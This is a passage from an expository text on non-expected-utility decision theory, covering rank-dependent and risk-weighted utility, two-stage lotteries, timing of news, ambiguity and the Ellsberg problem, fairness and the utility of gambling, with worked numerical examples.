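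Soo Hong Chew, Eddie Dekel and Fishburn each developed theories with this property in the 1980s. In Dekel's version, the value V of a lottery is the number that solves

p₁s(o₁, V) + … + pₖs(oₖ, V) = V.

Here s(o, V) is a score for prize o that may depend on V, the value of the whole lottery. The worst prize always scores 0 and the best scores 1. If two lotteries have the same V, each prize has the same score in both, so the sum for a mixture of them is pV + (1−p)V, which equals V. If the scores don't depend on V, they are ordinary utilities and the formula gives expected utility.

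A simpler theory that satisfies betweenness is weighted utility, the rule we used to show that substitutability doesn't follow from the other five axioms. If each prize has a value v and a weight w, a lottery is worth

(p₁w₁v₁ + … + pₖwₖvₖ) / (p₁w₁ + … + pₖwₖ).

This rule can produce the usual answers to Allais's problem. Suppose winning nothing has value 0 and weight 3, winning 100 has value 0.85 and weight 1, and winning 500 has value 1 and weight 1. Gamble 1 is then worth 0.850 and Gamble 2 about 0.840, while Gamble 3 is worth about 0.034 and Gamble 4 about 0.036. An agent who follows this rule prefers 100 to K, which is worth about 0.77, so its choice of Gamble 4 is the violation.

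Weighted utility keeps more of substitutability than betweenness alone does. Equally good prizes can still replace each other, but sometimes only at a different probability. In the earlier example, b was exactly as good as a coin toss between a and c, and a 50% chance of b, with c otherwise, was worth 1/3. A two-thirds chance of the coin toss, with c otherwise, is also worth 1/3. If the other prize is a instead of c, both lotteries are worth 2/3. When the coin toss replaces b, the probability has to rise from a half to two thirds, whatever the rest of the lottery contains.

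Even this may be too strict. Fishburn imagines someone who is indifferent between keeping what she has and tossing a coin to win $2,000 or lose $1,000. If the other prize is a win of $2,000, she would exchange a 50% chance of no change for a 40% chance of the coin toss. If the other prize is a loss of $1,000, she would need a 60% chance of the toss. Fishburn finds these judgements reasonable. Weighted utility rules them out because the chance she would need depends on the other prize, but betweenness permits them.

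We can picture the difference by drawing lotteries over three prizes as points in a triangle, with a sure prize at each corner. Lines join the points that are equally good. Under expected utility, these lines are straight and parallel. Under betweenness, they are still straight, but their slopes can vary. Under weighted utility, the straight lines are either all parallel or, when extended, all meet at one point outside the triangle.

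### Weighting by rank

Other theories keep the utilities of expected utility theory and change the probabilities. Transforming each probability separately, which is the obvious method, leads to absurd results. If we square the probabilities in [0.5: $100, 0.5: $101] and take utility to be the number of dollars, the lottery is worth 0.25 × 100 + 0.25 × 101 = 50.25. A sure $100 is worth 100, although the lottery never pays less than $100.

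The economist John Quiggin solved this problem in 1982 by making the weight of a prize depend on its rank. List the prizes from the worst, o₁, to the best, oₖ, and let Pᵢ be the chance of getting oᵢ or something higher on the list. The value of the lottery is

(r(P₁) − r(P₂))u(o₁) + (r(P₂) − r(P₃))u(o₂) + … + r(Pₖ)u(oₖ),

where r is an increasing function with r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1. The weights always add up to 1, so the lottery over $100 and $101 is now worth $100.25 when r squares the probabilities. Economists call this rank-dependent utility. The squaring agent that reduces first follows it, with r(p) = p², although Quiggin's original version required r(0.5) to be 0.5.

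Suppose this agent faces Allais's gambles and gives 100 a utility of 0.6. Gamble 1 is worth 0.600 and Gamble 2 about 0.592, while Gamble 3 is worth about 0.007 and Gamble 4 is worth 0.010. Moving from Gamble 1 to Gamble 2, or from Gamble 3 to Gamble 4, gives the agent a 10% chance of 500 in place of 100 but lowers the chance of winning at least 100 by one percentage point. When that chance falls from 1 to 0.99, its square falls by 0.0199, but when it falls from 0.11 to 0.10, its square falls by only 0.0021. In line with Allais's reason, losing the last percentage point before certainty therefore matters more than nine times as much as the same loss at 0.11.

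This agent values K at (10/11)², or about 0.83, and prefers it to a sure 100, so its choice of Gamble 1 breaks independence. The weighted agent gave the same two answers but broke the axiom in the other pair. Squaring can't represent someone who gives the usual answers and also prefers 100 to K. Her utility for 100 would have to be above 0.83, but then she would choose Gamble 3, contrary to the usual answers. A different r can represent her preferences.

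Rank-dependent utility keeps part of substitutability. If two gambles give the same prize on some of Savage's tickets, changing that shared prize does not affect the preference between them, as long as the tickets have the same order from worst to best in all the gambles involved. In Allais's problem the order changes, because Gamble 2 pays less on ticket 1 than on tickets 12 to 100, while Gamble 3 pays more. If the shared prize on tickets 12 to 100 rose from 500 to 1,000 instead of falling from 100 to nothing, those tickets would stay at the top of the order throughout, and the preference would have to stay the same.

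Wakker (1996), in *The sure-thing principle and the comonotonic sure-thing principle*, proves that removing this restriction turns every version of rank-dependent utility that theorists had derived from axioms by then into expected utility. The result requires a rich enough set of prizes or events, and Wakker constructs an exception with only five states and two prizes.

Rank-dependent utility also allows the original swap of an apple for a banana, because two sure prizes with the same utility have the same effect in any lottery. The theory restricts only swapping a sure prize for an equally good gamble, or one gamble for another. Weighted utility may not allow the apple and the banana to be swapped, because they could have the same value but different weights.

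Fishburn gives an example with coin tosses against rank-dependent utility too. Someone might value a toss between −$1,000 and $0 at −$300, a toss between $2,000 and $2,002 at $2,001, and a toss between −$300 and $2,001 at $600. The same person might value a toss between −$1,000 and $2,000 at $200, a toss between $0 and $2,002 at $900, and a toss between $200 and $900 at $450. Under the theory, each of the four original sums (−$1,000, $0, $2,000 and $2,002) has the same weight in both calculations, so the two final values should be equal. Fishburn thinks a careful person could still give $600 and $450.

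### Risk-weighted expected utility

Many economists put forward rank-dependent theories as descriptions of behaviour. Buchak argues in *Risk and Rationality* (2013) that a rational agent may follow such a theory, because the agent may care about "global" properties of an action, such as its worst possible result.

Her formula is equivalent to the one above, but it starts from the worst prize and adds the improvements one at a time:

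u(o₁) + r(P₂)(u(o₂) − u(o₁)) + … + r(Pₖ)(u(oₖ) − u(oₖ₋₁)).

The agent is sure to do at least as well as the worst prize, so the utility of that prize counts in full. Each improvement counts according to r, which measures how much the agent cares about the better possible outcomes. Buchak calls this risk-weighted expected utility. Unlike Quiggin, she applies it to the agent's own degrees of belief as well as to given probabilities.

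Buchak (2017), in *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, illustrates the formula with a choice between a dull, stable job with a utility of 4 and a job at a risky start-up. The start-up has a 20% chance of utility 1, a 50% chance of 4, a 29% chance of 6 and a 1% chance of 7. Its expected utility is 4.01, so an expected utility maximiser would just prefer it. If r squares the probabilities, the start-up is worth

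1 + 0.8² × 3 + 0.3² × 2 + 0.01² × 1 ≈ 3.10,

and the agent takes the stable job. An agent that uses square roots instead values the start-up at 4.88. All three agents agree about how good each result is and how likely it is.

Buchak concludes that utilities and probabilities don't determine what to do, because an agent also has to decide how far to trade a secure minimum for a chance of something better. Expected utility maximisers have made this decision too, by weighting every improvement by exactly its probability, which Buchak calls being globally neutral. Ahmed explains in *Lara Buchak's Risk and Rationality* that Buchak accepts that maximising expected utility is sufficient for rational preference but denies that it is necessary.

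Buchak uses a theorem like von Neumann and Morgenstern's to answer the worry that adding r could justify any choice. If an agent's preferences satisfy her axioms, which are strictly weaker than those for expected utility, they determine a single set of probabilities, a single r, and utilities that are unique up to scale and zero point. So r can be inferred from an agent's choices just as its utilities can, and preferences that violate the axioms still count as irrational.

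Buchak must also answer the money-pump arguments, since the squaring agent that paid the trader is one of her risk-avoidant agents. She argues that no money pump shows that only expected utility maximisers are rational. She also denies that her theory is just expected utility theory with more detailed outcomes. If it were, her dispute with Savage would be largely about description.

*Rational risk‐aversion* (2024) also rejects expected utility, but it defends betweenness as a requirement of rationality and points out that Buchak's theory violates it. The squaring agent, for example, values both b and the gamble [0.8: a, 0.2: c] at 0.64. A coin toss between them reduces to [0.4: a, 0.5: b, 0.1: c], which is worth only 0.576. The agent would therefore pay to avoid a coin toss between two options it values equally.

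A defender of Buchak's theory can reply that the coin toss is a third lottery with its own spread of results, which the agent judges as a whole like any other. This reply is consistent, but it is harder to accept than the usual answers to Allais's problem. There, the shared prize determines whether the agent is guaranteed a fortune. Here, both sides of the coin lead to something worth 0.64, and it is difficult to say what the agent is giving up value to avoid.

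Those who accept betweenness but reject the full independence axiom also face a difficulty. The natural argument for betweenness is that the agent does equally well on heads and on tails, but Savage used the same reasoning by cases about the tickets to reach full independence. They therefore have to hold that such reasoning is safe when all the cases are equally good but unsafe when another case is better or worse.

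*Rational risk‐aversion* also objects that Buchak's agents can't adjust their risk attitudes to the size of the stakes. For sums small enough that utility is proportional to money, the squaring agent values a coin toss for $3 at 75 cents, so it prefers a sure dollar. A milder r would remove this excessive caution about small sums, but the same r would apply when the agent's house was at risk. Any further caution about the house would have to come from the agent's utilities, although Buchak introduced r because she thought utilities couldn't account for every reasonable attitude to risk.

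## The view that the stages of a lottery can matter

An agent that folds back keeps substitutability and avoids the change of mind that exposes other agents to the money pump, but it gives up decomposability. Economists who defend such agents argue that the stages can affect things a person has reason to care about, such as when she learns the result, how well she knows the odds and how often she has to wait for news.

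### Segal's two-stage lotteries

Segal (1990), in *Two-Stage Lotteries without the Reduction Axiom*, studies lotteries whose prizes are tickets for simple lotteries. His compound independence axiom is substitutability applied to the tickets. It requires that, for any p above zero, L ⪰ M exactly when

[p: L, 1−p: N] ⪰ [p: M, 1−p: N],

where L, M and N remain separate lotteries that the agent plays at the second stage. The axiom doesn't mention the simple lotteries we would get by multiplying out the probabilities.

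Reduction supplies that link by making each of the two trees exactly as good as the simple lottery with the same final probabilities. The agent must therefore rank those simple lotteries in the same order as L and M. This is the independence axiom for simple lotteries, and with continuity it gives expected utility.

Segal points out that each axiom on its own is compatible with any preferences over simple lotteries. If a rule gives each simple lottery a certainty equivalent, we can extend the rule to trees either by reducing them first or by folding them back, as with the two squaring agents. Someone who gives the usual answers to Allais's problem can therefore keep either axiom.

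Expected utility can still be derived without assuming reduction, however. Segal does this by proposing weaker axioms, which compare two-stage lotteries by their chances of yielding a ticket that dominates, or is dominated by, a given simple lottery. He also uses axioms of this kind to derive rank-dependent utility.

Dillenberger (2010), in *Preferences for One-Shot Resolution of Uncertainty and Allais-Type Behavior*, follows Segal in replacing reduction with a much weaker condition called time neutrality. Under this condition, if only one stage of a lottery involves chance, the agent doesn't care which stage it is. A time-neutral agent that obeys compound independence uses the same rule at both stages, as the squaring agent does when it folds back. Such an agent breaks decomposability only if its rule isn't expected utility.

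An agent that maximises expected utility at each stage can also violate decomposability if it uses different utilities at different stages. It then violates time neutrality too.

### Learning the result early or late

*Risk in a simple temporal framework for expected utility theory* (Pope and Selten, 2010) describes a business opportunity that someone must accept or refuse now. It will produce a gain or a loss ten periods later, and she knows the probability of each. Pope and Selten argue that she still lacks relevant information because she doesn't know when she will learn the outcome. If she learns after one period that she will make a gain, she can borrow against it to fund another venture. If she learns that she will make a loss, she can cut her spending gradually.

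Other people may prefer to wait for the result. Pope and Selten imagine a two-dollar ticket with a one-in-a-million chance of a million dollars. Hope may be most of what the buyer gets for her money, and it lasts longer if the draw is late.

Kreps and Porteus (1978), in *Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty and Dynamic Choice Theory*, give axioms for agents that care when a lottery's uncertainty resolves. In a simple case with two dates, the agent receives a prize at the later date, and u(o) is the utility of prize o at that date. An increasing function f converts later utility into value at the earlier date. If the agent learns the result early, the lottery is worth the average of f(u):

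p₁f(u(o₁)) + … + pₖf(u(oₖ)).

If it learns the result late, the lottery is worth f of the average:

f(p₁u(o₁) + … + pₖu(oₖ)).

Both lotteries give every prize the same final probability. If f is a straight line, they have the same value, as decomposability requires.

A convex f, which gets steeper as utility rises, makes the agent prefer to know early. For example, if f squares its input and the agent has an even chance of utility 1 or 0, early news gives an average of 0.5 × 1² + 0.5 × 0² = 0.5, while late news gives 0.5² = 0.25. Good news raises the square from 0.25 to 1, but bad news lowers it only from 0.25 to 0, so hearing early raises the average.

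A concave f, which flattens as utility rises, has the opposite effect. If f takes square roots, early news is still worth 0.5, but late news is worth √0.5, or about 0.71, so the agent prefers to find out later.

Among lotteries that resolve at the same date, the agent maximises expected utility, but it uses u for late lotteries and f(u) for early ones, so the date can reverse a choice. Suppose u assigns 1, 0.6 and 0 to the prizes a, b and c, and f(x) = x². A sure b is worth f(0.6) = 0.36. A coin toss between a and c is worth 0.5 if the agent learns the result early and f(0.5) = 0.25 if it learns late, so the agent prefers the toss to b only when it learns early. As Kreps and Porteus note, no single utility function over payoffs can represent choices like these.

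The borrower benefits from early news because it gives her more options. Her final results may therefore differ, so her case isn't yet a counterexample to decomposability. *Time Consistency Temporal Resolution and Separation* (Kubler, Selden and Wei, 2026) distinguishes this planning value from the "pure psychic preference" for early or late news in Kreps and Porteus's model. Only the psychic preference is a reason to rank two lotteries differently when they lead to the same prizes with the same probabilities.

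*Anxiety and Decision Making with Delayed Resolution of Uncertainty* defends a preference that depends on a lottery's stages by appealing to how it feels to live with an unresolved gamble. A person who reflects on her choice may want to take that feeling into account. The paper proposes a form of rank-dependent utility that does this, with a weighting function for each period.

A general preference for early news limits how far an agent's attitudes to risk can depart from expected utility. Grant, Kajii and Polak (2000), in *Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty and Recursive Non-expected Utility Models*, consider agents that fold back using either a rank-dependent rule or one that satisfies betweenness. If such an agent never prefers late resolution, its preferences almost reduce to those of Kreps and Porteus, with expected utility at each stage.

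### Pope's objection about delay

In section 3.3.3 of their book, von Neumann and Morgenstern avoid questions about timing by placing all the events that an agent compares at one standard moment, preferably in the immediate future.

The economist Robin Pope has argued that the axioms contradict each other. An agent that faces a lottery doesn't yet know its prize, so there must be some delay between choosing and learning the result. But the theory values a lottery using only the utilities its prizes have once the agent knows which one it has won, as if there were no delay. Making the delay very short doesn't solve the problem, Pope argues, because there is still a delay. Pope also thinks the same contradiction undermines Savage's sure-thing reasoning, which starts from what a person would choose if she already knew the result.

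The charge of contradiction is too strong, because an agent that maximises expected utility satisfies all the axioms. It can do so however long it waits, provided it gives the wait itself no value. Placing every event at one moment leaves out what happens before that moment, but does not imply that nothing happens.

Pope's argument is stronger as an objection to what the theory leaves out. The value of hope and of planning depends on what the agent doesn't yet know, and a theory based only on the final prizes doesn't represent either separately. We could respond by limiting the theory to cases where the delay doesn't matter to the agent, but it would then cover fewer choices than its supporters usually claim.

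Pope and Selten also reject Kreps and Porteus's theory. They think the date when the outcome is learned should matter less as one prize becomes nearly certain, and they argue that the theory can't meet this condition. They treat the value of a lottery that resolves on a given date as the average of the values its prizes have when learned on that date.

The formula for late news doesn't work this way, because it applies f after taking the average. If f squares its input and the lottery gives a chance p of utility 1, early news is worth p and late news is worth p². The difference, p(1−p), is 0.25 at even odds but less than 0.01 when p is 0.99, and it disappears when the prize is certain. So the objection doesn't apply to this version of the theory.

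They also object to the substitution axiom that Kreps and Porteus keep at each date, which they think has no intuitive interpretation. They would rather examine all the satisfactions in a particular decision than look for axioms that cover every case. This view is more radical than Segal's, since it gives up substitutability as well as decomposability.

### Uncertainty about the odds

A two-stage lottery can also represent a gamble with unknown probabilities. The first stage determines the probabilities, and the second draws a prize according to them.

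Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, apply this idea to agents that have several probability distributions in mind. Suppose the agent believes that distribution j is correct with probability qⱼ, and the gamble has expected utility Uⱼ under that distribution. The agent ranks gambles by

q₁f(U₁) + … + qₘf(Uₘ).

This is the Kreps and Porteus formula with the possible distributions in place of early news. The agent may never learn which distribution was correct.

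Suppose an urn is equally likely to contain only winning balls or only losing balls, where winning has utility 1 and losing has utility 0. Let f be the square root. A bet on drawing a winning ball scores 0.5 × √1 + 0.5 × √0 = 0.5. Squaring reverses the square root and gives 0.25, so the agent values the bet the same as a known 25% chance of winning. If the agent knows that exactly half the balls win, the score is √0.5, and squaring gives 0.5. The final probability of winning is one half for both urns, but the bet on the uncertain urn is worth half as much.

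Klibanoff and colleagues call this ambiguity aversion and show that it corresponds to a concave f. When f is a straight line, the agent combines the two stages into final probabilities and maximises expected utility as usual. Their example is a manager who consults several experts. She may estimate a 20% probability that a particular expert is right, but she trusts this estimate less than a 20% chance in a lottery with known odds, so she acts on it more cautiously.

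An advantage of the model is that it separates what the agent believes from how much the agent minds being unsure. In the older "maxmin" model, an agent considers a set of probability distributions and judges each gamble by the worst of them. If the set gets larger, we can't tell whether the agent has become less informed or more cautious. In Klibanoff and colleagues' model, a change in information appears in the probabilities qⱼ and a change in caution appears in f. Their model can also represent moderate caution. Maxmin, which gives the bet on the uncertain urn a value of zero, is the extreme case in which ambiguity aversion is unlimited.

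### Ellsberg's problem

Daniel Ellsberg presented the best-known problem of this kind in 1961. One third of the balls in an urn are red, and the rest are black or yellow in unknown proportions. People choose between a $10 bet on red and a $10 bet on black. They also choose between a $10 bet on "red or yellow" and a $10 bet on "black or yellow".

Many people choose red in the first pair and "black or yellow" in the second, the bets with known odds. No probabilities for the colours can explain both choices. The first implies that red is more likely than black, and the second implies that black is more likely than red, since yellow wins in both bets of the second pair. The choices also violate Savage's sure-thing principle, because the pairs differ only in that yellow loses in the first and wins in the second.

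Segal (1987), in *The Ellsberg Paradox and Risk Aversion*, explains these choices by modelling the unknown odds as the first stage of a lottery. His model keeps independence but drops reduction. Dillenberger and Segal (2015), in *Recursive Ambiguity and Machina's Examples*, describe how the agent values a bet in this model. For each possible composition of the urn, the agent finds the bet's certainty equivalent. The agent then treats the bet as a lottery over these certainty equivalents and values that lottery by the same rule.

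For example, suppose the agent considers three compositions equally likely: the balls that aren't red are all black, half black and half yellow, or all yellow. We can apply Klibanoff and colleagues' rule with the square root, and Segal's method with the rank-dependent rule that squares probabilities. The last two columns show the known chance of winning that would be exactly as good as each bet:

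| Bet | Chance of winning under the three compositions | Smooth model | Segal's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Black | 2/3, 1/3, 0 | 0.216 | 0.294 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3, 2/3, 1 | 0.637 | 0.567 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3, 2/3, 2/3 | 0.667 | 0.667 |

To check the 0.294, we square the three chances for black to get the values 4/9, 1/9 and 0. The agent has a one-third chance of the best value and a two-thirds chance of at least the middle one. Squaring these chances gives a weight of 1/9 to the best value and 4/9 − 1/9 = 3/9 to the middle one. The bet is therefore worth (1/9)(4/9) + (3/9)(1/9) = 7/81, which is the square of about 0.294.

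Both agents make Ellsberg's choices. If they multiplied out the probabilities, black would have a one-third chance of winning and "red or yellow" a two-thirds chance, so they would be indifferent between the bets in each pair. With these beliefs, they prefer known odds only because they violate decomposability.

The two accounts disagree about the urn that contains only winning balls or only losing balls. All the chance in that bet lies in the urn's composition, which settles the outcome. A time-neutral agent of Segal's kind is therefore indifferent between this bet and a draw from an urn known to be half and half. Klibanoff and colleagues' agent values this bet at 0.25 and the draw from the half-and-half urn at 0.5. It treats risk about the composition as a different kind of risk from that in the draw, while Segal's agent uses one rule for both and dislikes only some ways of combining them.

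Both also differ from Choquet expected utility, a rival theory in which the weights on events need not add up like probabilities. One of Machina's examples against that theory uses a slightly bent coin and an urn with two balls. Nobody knows which way the coin is bent, and each ball may be black or white. One bet pays nothing if the ball drawn is white. If it is black, the bet wins $8,000 on heads and loses $8,000 on tails. The other bet pays nothing on heads. On tails, it wins $8,000 if the ball is white and loses $8,000 if it is black.

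Machina thinks that someone who dislikes unknown odds could reasonably prefer the first bet, since the coin is close to fair and the urn may be far from even. Choquet expected utility requires indifference between the two bets. Dillenberger and Segal show that folding back permits the preference Machina describes when the coin's bias is small. If the bias is large and the agent believes that the balls probably have different colours, the preference reverses. In another of Machina's examples, their method also removes the indifference, but it favours the opposite bet to the one he predicted.

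Klibanoff and colleagues concede that it is debatable whether violating Savage's principle in such cases is rational, but they think many people would stand by their choices after deliberating. Segal goes further and says it is rational under his procedure to prefer known odds.

### News in instalments

Dillenberger studies how many times an agent receives news. He imagines an anxious student who wants her exam grade as soon as possible but would rather wait for it than hear the mark for each question separately. She likes early news but dislikes gradual news, so the two attitudes are distinct. Dillenberger assumes time neutrality to study the attitude toward gradual news by itself.

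An agent has a preference for one-shot resolution if it never prefers a two-stage lottery to the simple lottery with the same final probabilities. In one version of Faruk Gul's 1991 theory of disappointment aversion, for example, the agent values a lottery by averaging its prizes, but gives double weight to any prize worse than the lottery itself. A 50% chance of a prize worth 1, with 0 otherwise, is then worth 0.5 / (0.5 + 2 × 0.5) = 1/3.

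Suppose the agent wins a prize if at least one of two coin tosses lands heads. If it hears only whether it has won, it has a 75% chance, worth 0.75 / (0.75 + 2 × 0.25) = 0.6. If it watches the tosses one at a time, it wins if the first lands heads and otherwise has a 50% chance, worth 1/3. An even chance of 1 or 1/3 is worth (0.5 + 2 × 0.5 × 1/3) / 1.5, or about 0.56. So the agent values the same chance of the same prize less if it watches the tosses.

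The losses can add up quickly. Suppose the agent starts with a score of 10, and each toss of a fair coin moves the score up or down by one. It wins the prize at 20 and gets nothing at 0, so its final chance of winning is one half. If it learns only the final result, the game is worth 1/3. If it watches every toss, it treats each one as if the score had only a one-in-three chance of going up, and the game is worth 1/1025, or about 0.001. The game could go on for a very long time, but if a single draw replaced all the tosses after a large enough number, this value would barely change.

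Dillenberger proves a similar result for a broad class of preferences. Any simple lottery can be split into stages that leave the final probabilities unchanged but make it worth almost as little as getting the worst prize for certain. His "gradual resolution premium" is the amount an agent would pay to learn the outcome all at once.

He also connects the dislike of gradual news with Allais's problem. His condition of negative certainty independence applies when an agent considers a lottery at least as good as a sure prize. If we mix both with any third lottery in the same proportion, the agent must not prefer the mixture that contains the sure prize. The condition lets mixing make the sure prize less appealing, because it is no longer certain, but not more appealing.

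This allows someone to prefer a sure $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000 and also prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000, a common pattern in Allais-type problems. It excludes the reverse pair of choices.

Dillenberger proves that a time-neutral agent that folds back satisfies this condition exactly when it prefers one-shot resolution. Folding back replaces every ticket with its certainty equivalent. Under the condition, undoing these replacements one at a time never makes the lottery worse. Restoring every ticket and multiplying out the probabilities gives the one-shot lottery, which must therefore be at least as good as the two-stage lottery.

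The squaring agent that folds back doesn't consistently prefer one-shot resolution. It values a coin toss between a and the gamble [0.8: a, 0.2: c] less than the one-shot version. But it values a coin toss between b and that gamble at 0.64 and the one-shot version at 0.576, so there it prefers the staged version. Dillenberger proves that every rank-dependent agent with a consistent preference for one-shot resolution maximises expected utility, and so is indifferent to the stages.

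The preference also affects how an agent values information. Wakker argued that an agent that never refuses free information must satisfy independence. Dillenberger's agents always consider complete information at least as good as any other, because it resolves everything at once and lets them choose the best action. But they may prefer no information to partial information, even when the partial information is free. A patient with this attitude might want a definitive diagnosis but refuse a test that would only change the odds.

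### One gamble under two descriptions

The main objection to all these agents is that their choices may depend on how someone describes a gamble. Suppose an agent will draw one of ten tickets, nine of which give a and one of which gives c. We can describe this as a single 90% chance of a. We can also describe it in two stages, where we first check whether the ticket is numbered 1 to 5, all of which give a, and if it isn't, we check whether it is one of the four other tickets that give a.

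If the squaring agent folds back along whichever tree is described, it values the gamble at 0.81 when described as a single chance and at 0.73 when described in two stages. A trader could exploit this with a sure prize worth 0.77. The trader describes the gamble in two stages and offers the sure prize in exchange, and the agent accepts. The trader then describes the same gamble as a single chance, and the agent pays a small fee to exchange back. The tickets have not changed, so the trader could repeat the process.

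Safra and Segal report in *Large Compound Lotteries* that multiplying out the probabilities and folding back produce conflicting rankings for all preferences except those that amount to expected utility. They add that it isn't straightforward to decide which method to use.

Defenders reply that describing a gamble in two stages does not give it two stages. The agent draws a single ticket and learns everything at once, so this gamble has one stage however the trader describes it. It would be a different gamble if the agent learned on Monday whether its ticket was in the first half and learned the rest on Friday. *A challenge to the compound lottery axiom* defends two-stage preferences on these grounds, especially when the uncertainties resolve at different times or are of essentially different kinds.

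This reply works well for Kreps and Porteus's agents, because the date of the news doesn't depend on how anyone describes the lottery. It also works for the student choosing between one letter with her grade and a separate letter for each question. But if all the letters arrive together and she opens them over ten minutes, it is unclear whether she receives the news once or several times. An agent that cares about stages needs to decide what separates them, and that decision may greatly affect how much it values a lottery with many small steps.

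The reply is weaker when the stages represent uncertainty about the odds. In Ellsberg's problem, the urn's composition is already fixed, the agent draws one ball, and it may never learn what the other balls were. No event in time separates the stages. We can even divide a draw from an urn known to be half winning balls in the same way. The first stage determines which numbered ball comes out, and the second reveals whether that ball wins. Each ball is certain either to win or to lose, so applying the square-root formula to these stages gives 0.25 instead of 0.5.

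Klibanoff and colleagues can reject this division because the agent knows the odds of drawing each ball. Their first stage contains only the agent's uncertainty about which probabilities are correct. This avoids the arbitrary value of 0.25, but the agent must be able to separate the chances it knows from those it has guessed. If it learns that a fair coin flip determined whether the urn was filled with winning or losing balls, it should treat the bet as an ordinary 50% chance and value it at 0.5, whereas it values the bet at 0.25 if it merely believes that the two possibilities are equally likely.

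## Whether the process can be counted as part of the outcome

An agent can also care about how a result comes about, apart from when the news arrives or how well it knows the odds. Some people want a decision to be fair, and some enjoy gambling. Both preferences appear to break the axioms. Many defenders of the axioms reply that the process belongs in the description of the prize, and including it there removes the violation. But this reply is so easy to make that the axioms may no longer rule out any preferences.

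### One treat and two children

The economist Peter Diamond raised the fairness problem in 1967, as an objection to John Harsanyi's use of expected utility to judge social arrangements. Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, gave the problem its best-known form. A parent has one treat that she can't divide. Let a be the prize in which her daughter gets it and b the prize in which her son does. She is indifferent between a and b, but she strictly prefers to toss a coin. The axioms rule this out in four lines:

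1. a ~ b, by assumption.
2. [0.5: a, 0.5: b] ~ [0.5: a, 0.5: a], by substitutability, which lets a replace b.
3. [0.5: a, 0.5: a] ~ a, by decomposability, since both sides give a with probability 1.
4. [0.5: a, 0.5: b] ~ a, by transitivity.

The last line contradicts her preference for the toss.

The right side of line 2 is a sham toss, in which the daughter gets the treat however the coin lands. A parent who wants both children to have a chance will think the sham toss no better than handing her the treat. That parent therefore accepts line 3 but rejects line 2, which violates substitutability. A parent who just liked tossing coins might reject line 3 instead.

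The theories that economists developed for Allais's problem don't explain the mother's preference for a coin toss. Rank-dependent utility and weighted utility both value a lottery by some kind of average of its prizes, so if she values the two gifts equally, the toss is worth the same as either gift. Her preference also violates betweenness. It does fit a rule that multiplies the daughter's chance by the son's, which values a fair toss at 0.25, a 60–40 draw at 0.24, and a certain gift to either child at 0.

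She also seems unable to settle on a result once the coin has landed. If her daughter wins, the outcome is a, but the parent prefers a toss to a, so she should toss again. The same reasoning applies after every toss, so nobody will ever get the treat. Bradley and Stefánsson observe in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency* that debates about dynamic inconsistency have mostly concerned aversion to risk and ambiguity, but that similar considerations apply to fairness. Machina's parent refuses a second toss because her son has already had his chance, so she is letting a past risk affect her choice.

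### The pleasure of gambling

Immediately after presenting their axioms, von Neumann and Morgenstern asked whether a person might get some utility, positive or negative, from the act of gambling itself, which expected utility would leave out. They answered that their axioms were not meant to avoid this possibility. Even 3:C:b, the decomposability axiom, seemed plausible to them given the psychology then available to economists. But they had in effect defined utility as whatever can be averaged using probabilities, so they concluded that a "specific utility of gambling" could not be stated without contradiction at that level. In the appendix they added in 1947, they again singled out 3:C:b as the axiom that would probably have to be abandoned or greatly changed in a theory of such a utility.

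Axiom 3:C:b rules out a fixed pleasure from each draw. Suppose every draw adds a pleasure worth 1 to the average of its prizes, and let u be worth 8 and v be worth 0. A single draw with a 25% chance of u and a 75% chance of v is worth 2 + 1 = 3. The agent could instead toss a coin, getting v on tails and a second toss between u and v on heads. The second toss is worth 4 + 1 = 5, so the first is worth 2.5 + 1 = 3.5. Both gambles give a 25% chance of u, so the axiom requires them to be equally good, which is possible only if the pleasure is zero.

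Harsanyi (1987), in *Von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities, Risk Taking, and Welfare*, takes the passage to mean that the theory disregards the utility of gambling. This claim is weaker than von Neumann and Morgenstern's, since a theory can disregard something without implying that including it would be contradictory.

Diecidue, Schmidt and Wakker (2004), in *The Utility of Gambling Reconsidered*, present a consistent model with two utility functions, u for prizes won in a risky lottery and v for sure prizes. The agent ranks risky lotteries by their expected value of u, and compares that value with v(x) when the alternative is a sure prize x. The model requires completeness, transitivity, a technical continuity condition, and independence for risky lotteries only. Fishburn (1980), in *A Simple Model for the Utility of Gambling*, had earlier added a gambling term to expected utility, and the 2004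 paper shows that his model can be rewritten as a special case of the newer one.

Their lotteries are probability distributions, so decomposability holds by definition. The pleasure of gambling breaks substitutability instead, contrary to what von Neumann and Morgenstern expected. Suppose a sure $x has value v(x) = x, while a prize of $x in a gamble has value u(x) = x + 1. A coin toss between $2 and nothing is then worth 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 2, the same as a sure $2. If we replace the $2 in that toss with the equally good toss and reduce, we get a 25% chance of $2, which is worth only 0.25 × 3 + 0.75 × 1 = 1.5, not the 2 that substitutability requires.

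An agent that dislikes gambling can give the usual answers to Allais's problem. In an example by Diecidue and colleagues, the agent has $10,000 in the bank and values a prize of x dollars at v(x) = ln(x + 10,000) − ln(10,000), but values any prize 5% less if it comes from a gamble. With prizes of $1 million and $5 million in place of Allais's 100 and 500, the agent prefers Gamble 1 (worth 4.62) to Gamble 2 (4.49), and Gamble 4 (0.59) to Gamble 3 (0.48).

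But the agent violates dominance, because it would keep its sure million rather than take a coin toss between $1.1 million and $1.2 million, which it values at about 4.52. The problem is general. Suppose a lottery gives x with probability 1−p and something better with probability p. Dominance requires the lottery to be at least as good as a sure x, however small p is. As p shrinks, the lottery's value approaches u(x), so u(x) can't be less than v(x). If the other prize is worse than x, the same reasoning shows that u(x) can't be more than v(x). After dealing separately with the best and worst prizes, Diecidue and colleagues conclude that the model satisfies dominance only if it is ordinary expected utility.

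Someone who enjoys gambling violates dominance in the other direction. According to Diecidue and colleagues, casino visitors sometimes bet the same stake on odd and on even at roulette. The winning bet covers the losing one unless the ball lands on zero, when both lose, so the visitor can lose money but can't win any. If v(x) = x and u(x) = x + 1, betting X on each is worth 1 − 2X/37 and not playing is worth 0, so betting is better for any stake below 18.5.

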